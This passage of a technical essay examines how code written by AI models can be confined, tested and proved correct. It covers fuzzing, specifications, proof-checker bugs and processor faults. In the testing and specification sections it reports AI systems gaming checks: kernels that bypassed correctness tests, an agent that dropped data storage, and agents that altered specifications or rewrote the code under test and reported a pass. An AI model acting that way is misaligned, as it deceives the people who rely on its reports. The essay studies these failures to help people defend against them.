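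Another approach is a limited form of proof-carrying code. When the kernel's verifier can't show that an access is safe, a solver outside the kernel searches for a proof, and a small checker inside the kernel confirms it. For the 800-byte buffer, the proof has 33 steps. But the first such checker, about 5,000 lines of C, was unproved. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it, including some that let it accept proof steps without checking them, and showed that a forged proof could get an unsafe program into the kernel. Their replacement, Keel, has a Lean proof covering its C code and runs 1.3 times as fast. It still relies on the kernel's verifier to produce the correct statement to prove. In *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF*, Fink (2026) proposes moving the entire search for proofs out of the kernel.

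### Confining code written by a model

To satisfy LFI's verifier, a model would have to leave the reserved registers alone and mask every address. If the model writes assembly, ordinary software can do most of this. LFI's original rewriting tool, about 1,500 lines long, turns normal assembly into the permitted forms, and LLVM's documentation describes a version built into its assembler. These tools also work on handwritten assembly, such as most of the video decoder dav1d, so they should work on a model's assembly too.

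A model that writes bytes directly has to follow the rules itself, because inserting a mask into a finished binary shifts the code after it and can break jumps. If the verifier rejects the result, the model can try again, which is harmless as long as the verifier is sound.

The closest experiments with language models concern eBPF. In *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave models 75 rejected programs to repair. A repair had to pass the kernel's verifier and a set of tests. Qwen3.6 27B, a fairly small open model, repaired 22 programs on its first attempt and 30 when allowed one retry. The verifier's log shows where it stopped checking, which may be far from the mistake. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the log with a diagnosis of where the program had lost the required property, the model repaired 38 programs on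 its first attempt and 44 with a retry.

The kernel's verifier rarely rejects code written by stronger models. In *HEIMDALL*, Dasu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had several models translate 51 eBPF programs from C to Rust, using ten combinations of model and method. The verifier accepted 471 of the 510 translations, but Dasu and colleagues could prove only 273 equivalent to the original. Claude Opus 4.6 did best when it also received the results of the equivalence check and could revise its work. All 51 of its translations then passed the verifier, and 50 were equivalent, assuming that the program's calls to the kernel succeed.

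### What confined code can still do

A confined program can still compute the wrong answer, as many of those translations did. It can also damage its own data. In the second row of the table of masked stores, the mask protects the host, but the store may overwrite something the program needs.

Sandboxed code can still harm the host by returning wrong results that the host uses without checking. Suppose an image decoder returns a picture size of four gigabytes, and the photo viewer copies that many bytes into a much smaller buffer. The viewer then overwrites its own memory, even though the decoder never left its sandbox. Yedidia and Garfinkel recommend RLBox, a tool that marks everything from the sandbox as untrusted and makes the host's code fail to compile until the programmer adds a check.

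Code can also misuse the calls it is allowed to make. One widely available eBPF program, bashreadline, records the commands that users type. For each command, it sends an 84-byte record out of the kernel but fills only part of it. The rest contains leftover data, including addresses that reveal the kernel's location in memory, which Linux randomises to hinder attackers. The verifier normally rejects a program that passes on stack memory it hasn't filled in, but it skips this check for programs loaded with monitoring privileges, such as bashreadline. Dasu and colleagues found leaks of this kind in ten open-source programs. When Claude Opus 4.6 translated one of these programs, it reproduced the leak.

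Finally, confined code may extract secrets through timing. Processors predict which way a branch will go and run ahead, and even when they discard the results, this leaves traces that a program can detect by timing its memory accesses. Spectre attacks exploit these traces. LFI's masks still apply while the processor runs ahead, so code can't use wrong predictions about its own branches to read outside the sandbox. But it may be able to extract data from the host or another sandbox by training the processor to predict wrongly while they run. Yedidia suggests using a feature of newer ARM processors that keeps the predictions for different programs separate, though Linux did not yet support it in 2024. *Hardware-Assisted Fault Isolation* (Narayan, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding support for sandboxes to the processor itself, partly to deal with Spectre.

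## What can testing show about code nobody has read or proved?

Most code that models write is neither proved correct nor run in a sandbox. Someone runs it on some inputs and keeps it if the results look right. Those results can be good evidence that the code works, but we can calculate limits on how strong that evidence is.

### What a run of passed tests proves

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets in use, and a tester draws n inputs independently from the same source. The chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

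p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a program passes 3,000 tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one input in 1,000, because a program with a higher failure rate would have had more than a 95% chance of failing at least one test. The contest programs that Wei and colleagues' models rewrote in assembly had about nine tests each. At the same confidence level, passing nine tests is compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%.

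Testing can bound how often code fails in use only if the test inputs are drawn the same way as the inputs in use. For example, the averaging function `(a + b) / 2` gives a wrong answer only when the 32-bit sum wraps around. If a tester draws a and b uniformly from the whole range, about half the tests fail. If the tester uses only numbers below 1,000, every test passes, no matter how many are run.

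In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that nobody can establish very low failure rates by testing. Airliner designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Supporting that figure with 95% confidence would require running a computer for three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years. Ten thousand computers running at once would still need 34 years, and the test would have to start again after any change to the program. Butler and Finelli also considered having several teams write the same program and choosing the output by vote. The combined failure rate is tiny if the versions fail independently, but nobody could run enough tests to show that they do. Versions written by a single language model probably share more mistakes than versions from separate teams.

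A fault can also be too rare to matter in ordinary use and still be useful to an attacker. Suppose a program misbehaves for exactly one value of a 64-bit input. A trillion random tests would find the fault with probability of about 10¹² / 2⁶⁴, or 5 in 100 million. Trying every value at a billion a second would take about 585 years. If all trillion tests pass, they show with 95% confidence that the failure rate on random inputs is below 3 in a trillion, but an attacker who knows the value can trigger the fault every time.

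### Choosing better inputs

Coverage-guided fuzzers record which parts of a program each input reaches, and keep those that reach something new. Suppose a program checks the first four bytes of a file one at a time, and processes the file only if they match a certain code. A random file has a one in 4.3 billion chance of passing. But a file with the right first byte gets one instruction further than the others, so the fuzzer keeps it and varies the next byte. Each byte has 256 possible values, so the fuzzer needs at most 1,024 attempts.

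This doesn't help find the 64-bit value if a single instruction compares all eight bytes, because a nearly correct value reaches no new code. Concolic execution (from "concrete" and "symbolic") does help. The tool runs the program on an ordinary input, say x = 5, and records each branch as a condition on x. If the program took a branch because x did not equal a constant K, the tool uses a solver to find an x that would take the other branch. The solver immediately returns K, which a trillion random tests would almost certainly miss.

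Someone hiding a backdoor can defeat the solver by having the program compare K with a cryptographic hash of x, because nobody knows a practical way to work back from such a hash to its input. Faults that nobody hid deliberately also vary greatly in how hard they are to find. In *Bug Synthesis*, Roy, Pandey and colleagues (2018) automatically generated faults that took a symbolic execution tool up to about 240 times as many tests to find as faults inserted by hand. A tool's score on hand-inserted faults can therefore overstate how well it finds other faults.

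A language model can instead read the code, identify a possible mistake and write a test for it. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two systems that Google runs on V8, the part of Chrome that executes JavaScript. Between April and September 2026, the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37 vulnerabilities and BigSleep, which has a model review each day's changes to the source, found 45. Only a quarter of the reported bugs were found by both. Groß thinks that figure is too low, and further experiments put the overlap at about 60%. On either estimate, each system found many vulnerabilities that the other missed.

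### Knowing when an output is wrong

A fuzzer can detect a crash without any information about what the program is for. To detect a wrong answer, it needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, which testers call an oracle.

Differential testing uses a second program as the oracle. *Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) gives an example from a Rust library that searches text for patterns. The pattern `.abb|b` means "any character followed by abb, or just b". In the text `zabb` it should match all four letters, but an older version of the library returned only `b`. matklad recommends comparing the fast algorithm with a simple, slow one on random inputs. A fuzzer that matklad wrote to do this found this bug and another one, though matklad knew from the start what the fuzzer was looking for.

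The second program can also be the first one with different settings. *GapForge* (2026) compiles each test program at four optimisation levels and looks for differences. In 24 hours it found 12 failures in GCC and LLVM, and in four of them the compiler had silently produced wrong code.

A program can be tested without its source code. *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* describes fuzzing ptxas, NVIDIA's tool for turning PTX into machine code, whose source NVIDIA does not publish. In three days, the fuzzing, done with the help of Codex and Claude, found 40 programs that ptxas miscompiled. After another week it had found about 80, though some of the miscompiles probably had the same cause. The checkers Volta, Racer and Dirigo compare GPU programs in PTX, so their proofs would not reveal these errors.

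False alarms are the main practical difficulty. *XLA from the Trenches* (2026) describes testing XLA, a Google compiler for machine-learning programs. At first, far more of the differences came from the tests than from the compiler, for example when a random input led to the square root of a negative number. According to the paper, engineers start ignoring the reports if even 5% of them are false. Without guidance, AI agents reported mostly crashes, which are easy to find, and had to be steered towards silent errors.

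In property-based testing, the oracle is a general rule. The tester writes a rule such as "the output of `sort` is in ascending order", and a tool generates lists and looks for one that breaks it. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had a Claude agent work out such rules from the code and documentation of more than 100 Python packages. It found that a NumPy function sometimes returned negative numbers from a distribution that has only positive ones. The researchers checked 50 of its 984 bug reports by hand and found that 56% were valid. Among the reports that Claude ranked highest, 86% were valid.

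One invalid report concerned a function that calculates the date of Easter. The agent assumed that Easter always falls on a Sunday, but the function can use the Julian calendar, whose dates differ from Gregorian dates. Only the library's maintainers could decide which rule was right.

| Method | What it adds to random testing | Does it need source code? |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage-guided fuzzing | Inputs that reach new code | No, but measuring coverage in a finished binary is slower |
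| Concolic execution | Inputs that take a chosen branch | No, but without it the tool needs a model of the processor's instructions |
| Differential testing | Another program's answers to compare with | No |
| Property-based testing | A general rule to check | Not to run the tests, but the rules often come from source and comments |

When any of these methods stops finding bugs, the program may be correct, or the method may have reached its limits. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) point out that Csmith had apparently found all the bugs it could in GCC and LLVM when other techniques found large numbers more. The programs Csmith generated could not reach certain parts of those compilers.

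One can measure such blind spots by planting errors. In *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, Regehr and Livinskii tested the translation validator Alive2 this way. They generated a function, changed it slightly at random, and ran both versions to confirm that their results differed. If Alive2 accepted one as a translation of the other, it had a bug.

### Code optimised against its tests

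The 3/n bound assumes that the tests had no influence on the code. A program that stores the answers to all n tests will pass them and may fail on everything else. Fresh random inputs prevent this, but leaving out work saves time, so if some wrong programs can still pass, the fastest candidate in a search for fast code is more likely than the others to be one of them. In the sorting example of Maaz and colleagues, the test checks only that the output is in order. A function that always returned an empty list would pass every time and be at least as fast as any correct sorting routine.

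Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, had a similar problem. In February 2025 it presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write GPU kernels and improve them over many rounds, and reported speedups of 10 to 100 times. Outside programmers soon found that one of the most impressive kernels was slower than the original. The AI-written kernel had returned a block of memory that still contained the reference program's correct answers, and the testing software had accepted them. Sakana acknowledged that its system had bypassed the correctness check, and began tightening the tests and revising its results.

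*TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how common such shortcuts are when models write kernels in Triton. The usual tests compare a kernel's output with PyTorch's on five random inputs. One shortcut is to write a Triton kernel that only copies data and let PyTorch do the multiplication. The output is correct, and even a proof of equivalence would succeed, but the model hasn't written the kernel it was asked for.

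The team added two defences. A rule-based program checks that the code really calls its Triton kernels and doesn't rely on PyTorch for the main work, and a second language model judges whether the kernel does what the task requires. The table gives the share of harder tasks, which combine several operations, that each model solved at least once in ten attempts:

| Model | Judged by tests alone | Judged by tests and both defences |
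|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton | 94% | 1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 81% | 15% |
| Claude 3.7 | 65% | 14% |
| TritonRL | 37% | 28% |

AutoTriton was trained by reinforcement learning, with test results as part of its reward, and it took shortcuts more often than the model it started from. TritonRL was rewarded only if its code also passed the two new checks. It scored worst of the four on tests alone, but it wrote more genuine kernels than the other three. However, the same checks were used for both training and scoring, so TritonRL may partly have learned to satisfy those particular checks.

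*Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a more recent case, in which a coding agent made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data. The result passed its tests. This can happen because a test that writes a record and reads it back a moment later will succeed even if the record exists only in temporary memory. The test would catch the problem only if someone thought to switch the machine off between the write and the read.

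Security fixes can go wrong in the same way. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious vulnerabilities. The models often added a check that made the tests pass but left the underlying fault in place.

A proof can replace some testing. Lorica describes lean-zip, a compression library in Lean, which AI agents repeatedly made faster. They could keep a change only if Lean still accepted a proof that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. lean-zip compressed 212 megabytes of test files in 4.57 seconds, while a Rust library took 5.77 seconds. The rule prevents agents from gaining speed by losing data. But the proof doesn't require the compressed file to be any smaller than the original, so the developers still have to measure file sizes.

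### Claude's C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes a much larger program whose correctness is supported only by tests. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, 100,000 lines of Rust, in two weeks for just under $20,000.

Because the agents worked without supervision, the tests determined what they worked on next. Carlini warns that the tests must be nearly perfect, because otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem. Most of the tests came from existing compiler test suites and open-source programs. Linux needed a special method, because all sixteen agents kept running into the same bug. Carlini used GCC to compile most of the Linux kernel's files, chosen at random, and Claude's compiler to compile the rest. If the resulting kernel didn't work, the fault was in one of the files compiled by Claude's compiler, and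 the agents could narrow it down by recompiling some of those files with GCC.

The finished compiler passed 99% of most test suites, including GCC's "torture tests". It could build Linux for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors, as well as SQLite, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom. It used GCC's assembler and linker for the demonstration, and the code it produced was slower than GCC's unoptimised code. Towards the end, new features and fixes frequently broke things that had worked.

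Programmers outside Anthropic then tested the compiler. In *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC*, shbhmrzd (2026) wrote small programs to test features such as recursion, macros, function pointers and floating-point rounding, and these printed the same results with either compiler. However, Regehr (2026), whose research group created the random program generator Csmith, cites a report on the project's website that the compiler had silently miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs. It had also miscompiled 5 of 101 programs from YARPGen, a newer generator that can predict what each of its programs should print.

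Regehr ran YARPGen himself, reduced each failing program to a few lines, and had OpenAI's Codex repair the compiler. Many of the bugs concerned signed and unsigned numbers. For example, a shortcut for division treated unsigned 32-bit numbers as if they all fit into signed ones. Numbers above 2,147,483,647 don't fit, so 3,357,492,005 becomes −937,475,291 when read as signed. Regehr considers these mistakes typical of someone who hasn't read the C standard closely, and says his group has never found one like them in GCC.

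After 11 repairs, about 200,000 YARPGen programs and then about 200,000 Csmith programs ran without a miscompilation. By the 3/n rule, the repaired compiler miscompiles fewer than one in 67,000 Csmith programs, compared with about one in seven before. This bound applies only to programs like Csmith's, and Regehr expects more bugs in the parts of C that neither generator uses. He can't say whether the repairs are good in any other sense, because he didn't read them: "I don't care to try to understand a vibe coded C compiler."

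Regehr had thought it quite possible that the agents would produce a compiler that handled only the programs they had tested it on. The small number of repairs shows that this didn't happen. But nobody could have predicted from the 99% pass rate that one random program in seven would go wrong.

### Bugs that cause no crash

Regehr had GCC and LLVM to compare with, but most new software has no such reference. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2, 2026) deals with this harder case. A logic bug breaks a rule that the software should follow, often an unwritten one. The program doesn't crash, so a fuzzer gets no signal.

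*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how researchers collected 21 known logic bugs from the database SQLite, an image library and two compression libraries. They gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code from before each repair and had it try four methods, three times per bug. In some trials they also told it which rule the code broke. Claude could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each run, and a bug counted as found if any input produced different results in the code before and after the repair.

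| Method | Bugs found from source code alone | Bugs found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reviews the code | 11 | 20 |
| Claude tries to prove the code correct in ordinary prose | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution with Claude's help | 0 | 2 |
| Fuzzing with Claude's help | 0 | 1 |

A failed step in a proof points to a possible bug, whether the proof is formal or informal. In the symbolic execution trials where Claude was told the rule the code had to follow, it identified 13 of the bugs by reading the code, but the symbolic execution engine confirmed only two. Being told the rule made a bigger difference than whether Claude reviewed the code or tried to prove it correct. Writing down what a program must do therefore makes its bugs easier to find, even without a formal proof.

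Newer models are also better at guessing the rule. Given only source code, agentic review found one of the 21 bugs using Claude Sonnet 4.5, five using Opus 4.5 and 15 using Mythos 5.2. But the scoring relied on the repaired versions, which don't exist for bugs nobody has found yet. A developer looking for such bugs would have to judge up to 1,000 suspicious inputs without a repaired version. All four methods also started from source code, which a model that writes binaries directly doesn't provide.

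The researchers then looked for unknown bugs and found some in macOS, the Rust compiler and Linux's eBPF verifier. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-line Rust program that reads memory after releasing it, which Rust is supposed to make impossible in ordinary code. The compiler had accepted such programs for more than seven years. Claude also found more than 100 flaws in the eBPF verifier, whose range calculations other researchers had already proved sound.

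## What must still be trusted after a binary has been proved correct?

After a complete binary has been proved correct, the specification, the proof checker and the processor must still be trusted. The compiler, the assembler and the linker no longer need to be, which removes most of the items in CompCert's trusted base. Such a proof also has to cover the runtime, which the proof of the compression library lean-zip did not. A Claude agent ran lean-zip 105 million times in search of crashes and found no memory errors in the proved code, but it found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the ready-made code that every compiled Lean program relies on.

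### Specifications that accept wrong programs

Suppose a model writes a binary that should delete every file more than 90 days old from one folder, and somebody proves that

1. afterwards, the folder contains no file more than 90 days old.

A binary that deleted every file would satisfy this, so the specification needs more conditions, such as

2. every other file is still in the folder, and
3. those files have the same contents as before.

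One way to look for such gaps is mutation testing, which means deliberately adding errors to the program and checking whether the altered versions, called mutants, still satisfy the specification.

| Mutant | Condition 1 only | Conditions 1 and 2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes only files more than 100 days old | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Deletes every file | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
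| Deletes the right files and empties the rest | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| Also deletes a file in another folder | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

The last mutant shows that the specification needs a fourth condition, that nothing outside the folder changes. Worked examples help catch the opposite mistake. A specification is too strict if it rejects the folder contents a tester recorded before and after a correct run.

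Neither method helps with a question nobody has thought of. If "age" means the time since a file was last modified, a file from 2019 that a user unpacks from an archive today may already count as seven years old. The binary would then delete it at once, as the specification requires. A specification can also be worse than the code it rejects. The source of the averaging function could overflow, and using it as the specification ruled out a version that always gives the true average.

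A theorem can also be true because its assumptions are impossible. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from FaithformBench, a test of models that translate mathematics into formal statements. The text to translate contained the deliberate mistake that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). A model called Kimina translated this into Lean but declared x to be a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step becomes provable. All the specially trained translation models in the test made silent changes of this kind, and the ones that were best at translating correct statements did so most often.

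A theorem about a binary would rest on an impossible assumption if no caller could meet its precondition. An easy way to guard against this is to produce one starting state that satisfies the precondition.

Some proofs are about a formal description of the program instead of the program itself. Tolmach and Klaus report that when researchers asked Claude for a formal description of etcd, a database that uses the Raft method to keep several servers in agreement, it returned more or less the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper. This passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. An AI-written description of a similar system, ZooKeeper, stored the servers' votes as a set. If a server changed its vote from A to B, the set contained both votes, while the real program overwrites the first. Across the leading AI models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax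 but about 46% for agreement with the code.

Proofs about machine code mostly avoid this problem, because ordinary software translates the bytes into formal instructions and the proofs use the same processor model for every program. That software could still contain a wrong rule, but Tolmach and Klaus point out that fixing the rule fixes every translation that used it, whereas a language model may make a new mistake each time.

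### When one model writes the code, the specification and the proof

If a model wrongly takes "old" to mean "created long ago", it will probably write that reading into both the program and the specification. The proof will then succeed because the two agree, and the proof checker can't detect the mistake. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which 89.5% of an agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the originals. In another study, some specifications that models wrote for Rust programs accepted wrong outputs or rejected right ones, and other models acting as judges missed a quarter of the failures.

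A model trying to finish a task may also change the specification. Spiwack (2026), in *Are we formal proofs yet?*, tried writing only the specifications for a small logic solver and leaving all the code and proofs to an agent. The agent altered specifications, assumed lemmas it should have proved, and once duplicated the entire program to avoid proving a change correct. Spiwack also made mistakes, forgetting parts of a 50-line invariant, and concluded that writing the program by hand without proofs would have been quicker. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes a similar problem with tests, in which an early version of Gemini was asked to test a deliberately faulty sorting routine but rewrote the routine correctly and reported that it passed.

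Spiwack recommends keeping the statements that matter apart from the proofs, so that any change to them stands out. Lean's developers have automated this. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, describes Comparator, a tool for proofs that may be malicious. The user puts the intended theorem in a separate file, which the model can't change. Comparator builds the model's proof inside a sandbox, exports it, checks it again outside the sandbox, and confirms that it proves the statement in the user's file.

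Comparator can't detect an error in the user's own statement. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number n above 2 is the sum of two primes p and q. Lean's natural numbers can't be negative, so 6 − 20 is 0. If the statement is written with (p + q) − n = 0 instead of p + q = n, then p = q = 3 satisfies it whenever n is 6 or more. A proof of this faulty statement passed all six of Comparator's checks, although (3, 3) was a correct answer for only one of the 999,998 even numbers Karazoupis tried, namely 6.

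A reader who knows Lean could spot that in a line or two, but longer specifications are harder to check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, discusses a recent AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem itself is short, but about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what it means, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a mistake in one would probably have made the theorem false.

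That reassurance is weaker for software. If the proofs about Signal defined an attacker without including something real attackers can do, the omission would only have made the theorems easier to prove.

Xena also warns that a formal proof may not prove the claim in the headline. OpenAI published Lean code with about 290 of its mathematical results in October 2026, and for some 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. A correct formal proof may also differ from the written argument it came with. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports such a difference in OpenAI's proof about fluid flow. This second kind of mismatch hardly matters for software, because users need the theorem and can ignore the written argument.

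It helps if the specification and the code have different authors. For its proof about the Linux kernel's zlib code, Anthropic used a format definition that people had published in the 1990s, so Claude could not have shaped it to suit the code. Two language models working separately are less independent, since they may have learned the same misreadings from the same texts.

### Holes in the proof checker

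The proof assistant Lean is a large program, but its creator, Leonardo de Moura, told Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that users need to trust only the part that checks finished proofs. The checker is small so that experts can examine it closely. It has to be nearly perfect, because a proof of one contradiction, such as 0 = 1, can be used to prove any statement.

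In July 2026 Ramana Kumar, one of CakeML's developers, unknowingly published such a proof, a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had used AI to produce. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one keeps halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the mistake to how Lean's checker handled certain data types. From each of these the checker generated an auxiliary type, dropping any parameter that the definition didn't use. It therefore never checked the expression that the proof supplied for that parameter, and a nonsensical expression there led to a contradiction. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the bug report.

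Kumar had also run the proof through nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, which accepted it because of an unrelated bug. nanoda's developer had just fixed that bug, but Kumar was using a version from a week earlier. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, takes this as evidence against independent checkers. He knew of no case where one had caught an error that the main checker missed. Two days later there were several such cases, after an OpenAI researcher had used an AI specialised in security to look for more mistakes in Lean's checker. De Moura reports that nanoda caught every mistake the AI found. These cases came from deliberate searches, but they show that a second checker does reduce the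 risk.

Paulson's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that Lean's and Rocq's checkers have built-in rules for recursive data types and functions. Several soundness bugs have occurred in those rules. Isabelle, HOL4 and HOL Light derive these types and functions from a few axioms, which is laborious but keeps the checker tiny. Paulson advises anyone who cares mainly about soundness to use HOL4 or HOL Light. Amazon's proofs about cryptographic code are in HOL Light, while Anthropic's no-crash proofs are in Rocq and those about Signal are in Lean.

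Rocq has had a similar problem. It sorts types into levels to prevent any type from containing itself, because such a type would lead to a contradiction. Users can switch this check off within a module. According to the OSV vulnerability database's entry *CVE-2026-72714*, Rocq fails to switch the check fully back on at the end of the module, although it reports that the check is on. A later proof can then derive a contradiction, and the command that lists a proof's assumptions finds none. OSV lists versions up to 9.2.0 as affected. Anyone rechecking a large AI-written Rocq proof can at least search it for the command that switches the check off.

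OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* describes a flaw in Rocq's check that every recursive function finishes. The logic depends on this check, because if Rocq accepted the definition f(n) = f(n) + 1, then f(0) would equal its own successor. The flaw lets through a disguised definition of roughly this kind.

If a model can add an axiom, a statement that the checker accepts without proof, it can get a false theorem accepted without exploiting a bug. The discussion *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?* explains that the checker treats a user's own axioms like the standard ones. According to the Lean Language Reference, Lean's blue check marks beside a theorem mean only that it follows from the axioms and definitions in the file and its imports. Coq and Lean each have a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on. Most Lean proofs use no more than three standard ones, so an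 extra one is easy to notice. The check marks can also be wrong. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, shows them next to a few lines of nonsense because of a bug outside the proof checker, in the way Lean handled strings.

Lean's developers have responded by adding checkers. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) announced four more in October. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved under close supervision that it can't accept a contradiction. That proof depends on Lean's original checker, which confirmed it, and on the assumption that ordinary set theory is consistent. A bug in Lean's compiler could still make con-leche run incorrectly, so the developers also made a Rust version and proved that it follows the same algorithm. Several programs with different bugs would now all have to accept a false proof for it to go unnoticed.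 Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, runs such checkers on invalid proofs to see which ones they reject.

The size of proof libraries is a new problem. De Moura writes that the current way of exporting proofs to other checkers won't scale to the billion-line libraries some mathematicians are proposing.

When Schmalz (2012) asked on a mailing list how much soundness bugs matter in practice, Paulson answered that he had never seen one ruin a piece of work, though he had seen many ruined by unrealistic models, wrong axioms or theorems about irrelevant properties. Those are probably still the bigger risks. But AI models can now search for holes in a checker, and a false proof about software would be harder to notice than Kumar's, because people would doubt a sudden disproof of the Collatz conjecture more readily than a theorem that another library never crashes.

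### The processor

An instruction-set model describes what the processor is supposed to do, but the chip may not match it. In 1994 users discovered that Intel's Pentium chip divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and got 1.33374 instead of 1.33382, because entries were missing from a table inside the chip. A program that used division could have had a valid proof of correctness and still given wrong answers on that chip. Intel later employed John Harrison to prove its arithmetic algorithms correct.

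An individual chip may be defective even if its design is correct. Google engineers reported in 2021 that a few processor cores in every several thousand machines silently miscalculated. One core encrypted data wrongly but reversed its own mistake when decrypting, so a test that did both on that core would have passed. Decrypting the data on any other machine produced gibberish.

Attackers can cause some hardware errors. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* mentions RowHammer, in which a program reads certain memory locations so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring ones. In 2015 Google researchers used it to escape from Native Client, a sandbox that checks machine code before running it. They flipped bits in code that the verifier had already approved, so that a jump used a register whose address had not been masked. Morrisett and colleagues' proof about the RockSalt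 checker could not have prevented this, because in the proof's model of x86, memory changes only when an instruction writes to it.

Other errors reveal data without changing the program's result. Zenbleed, a bug in some AMD processors that Tavis Ormandy published in 2023, affects an instruction that should fill half a register with zeros. The processor model used in a proof assumes that it always does, but on the affected processors that half could contain another program's data after the processor mispredicted a branch. glibc's string routines use such registers constantly, so an attacker could read passwords as other programs handled them.

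A binary with no bugs can still leak secrets through side channels. In 2022, "Hertzbleed" described a timing attack that recovered a secret key over a network from constant-time code, which never lets a secret influence a branch or a memory address and was supposed to be safe from such attacks. The attack works because many processors change their clock speed according to how much power they use, and power use depends slightly on the numbers being processed. A more detailed model of the processor could include clock speed, but somebody would have to describe how it varies on every chip, and a mistake in that description could invalidate the proof.

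### How far proofs can make AI safe

Kleppmann argues that most companies avoided formal proofs because bugs cost them less than proofs would. Proving the seL4 operating-system kernel correct took an expert about half a day for each line of C. If AI does that work, he expects people to stop reading AI-written code, just as they don't read a compiler's output. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues for proofs on security grounds. Mozilla used AI to fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined, but attackers have similar models and need only one remaining bug. A proof can exclude every bug of a certain kind. Galois sells formal verification, but this argument doesn't depend on that.

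The Collatz case showed that an invalid proof can get past a checker, so Kleppmann overstated the point when he wrote in December 2025 that this was virtually impossible. But the fix took only an hour, and it protects every later proof, whereas fixing a bug in an ordinary program protects only that program. For software with a clear specification, the optimists have the stronger argument.

Others want proofs about AI systems and their effects. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. In 2024, a larger group led by David Dalrymple set out a related plan that requires a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a proof that the AI meets that specification. ARIA, a British research agency, hopes in its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*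 that AI with such guarantees could work in areas where a person now has to oversee every step.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* compares the plan with structural engineering. Structural engineers also use mathematical models, to estimate how much load a bridge can bear, but the plan promises far stronger guarantees about far more complicated things. Dickson thinks most of the harms people fear from AI have no formal specification.

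A machine that makes DNA to order shows where the two sides differ. One could prove that its software produces a sequence only if an approved laboratory has signed the request. Proving that no sequence it makes will hurt anybody would require a model of human biology that predicts the effect of any possible sequence, and nobody has one.

Tegmark and Omohundro would answer that the first theorem is the useful one, because safety then depends on controlling dangerous equipment and nobody has to predict every consequence of using it. This answer is good but incomplete, since the approved laboratory still has to judge which sequences are harmless and may ask an AI to help.

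Modelling a range of behaviour partly answers the objection that the world may not behave like the model. If a proof about a reactor's controls holds for any temperature change up to 5 degrees a second, nobody needs to know the exact rate. Adversaries make this harder because they look for whatever the range leaves out. For example, someone might open the DNA machine and bypass its software. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest hardware that erases its keys when it detects tampering, but its sensors are physical devices, and a theorem about them also depends on a model. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, by the developer of a widely used testing tool, describes a chain from desired properties to specification, implementation and reality, with a gap at every link. A proof about a binary can close the gap between specification and implementation.

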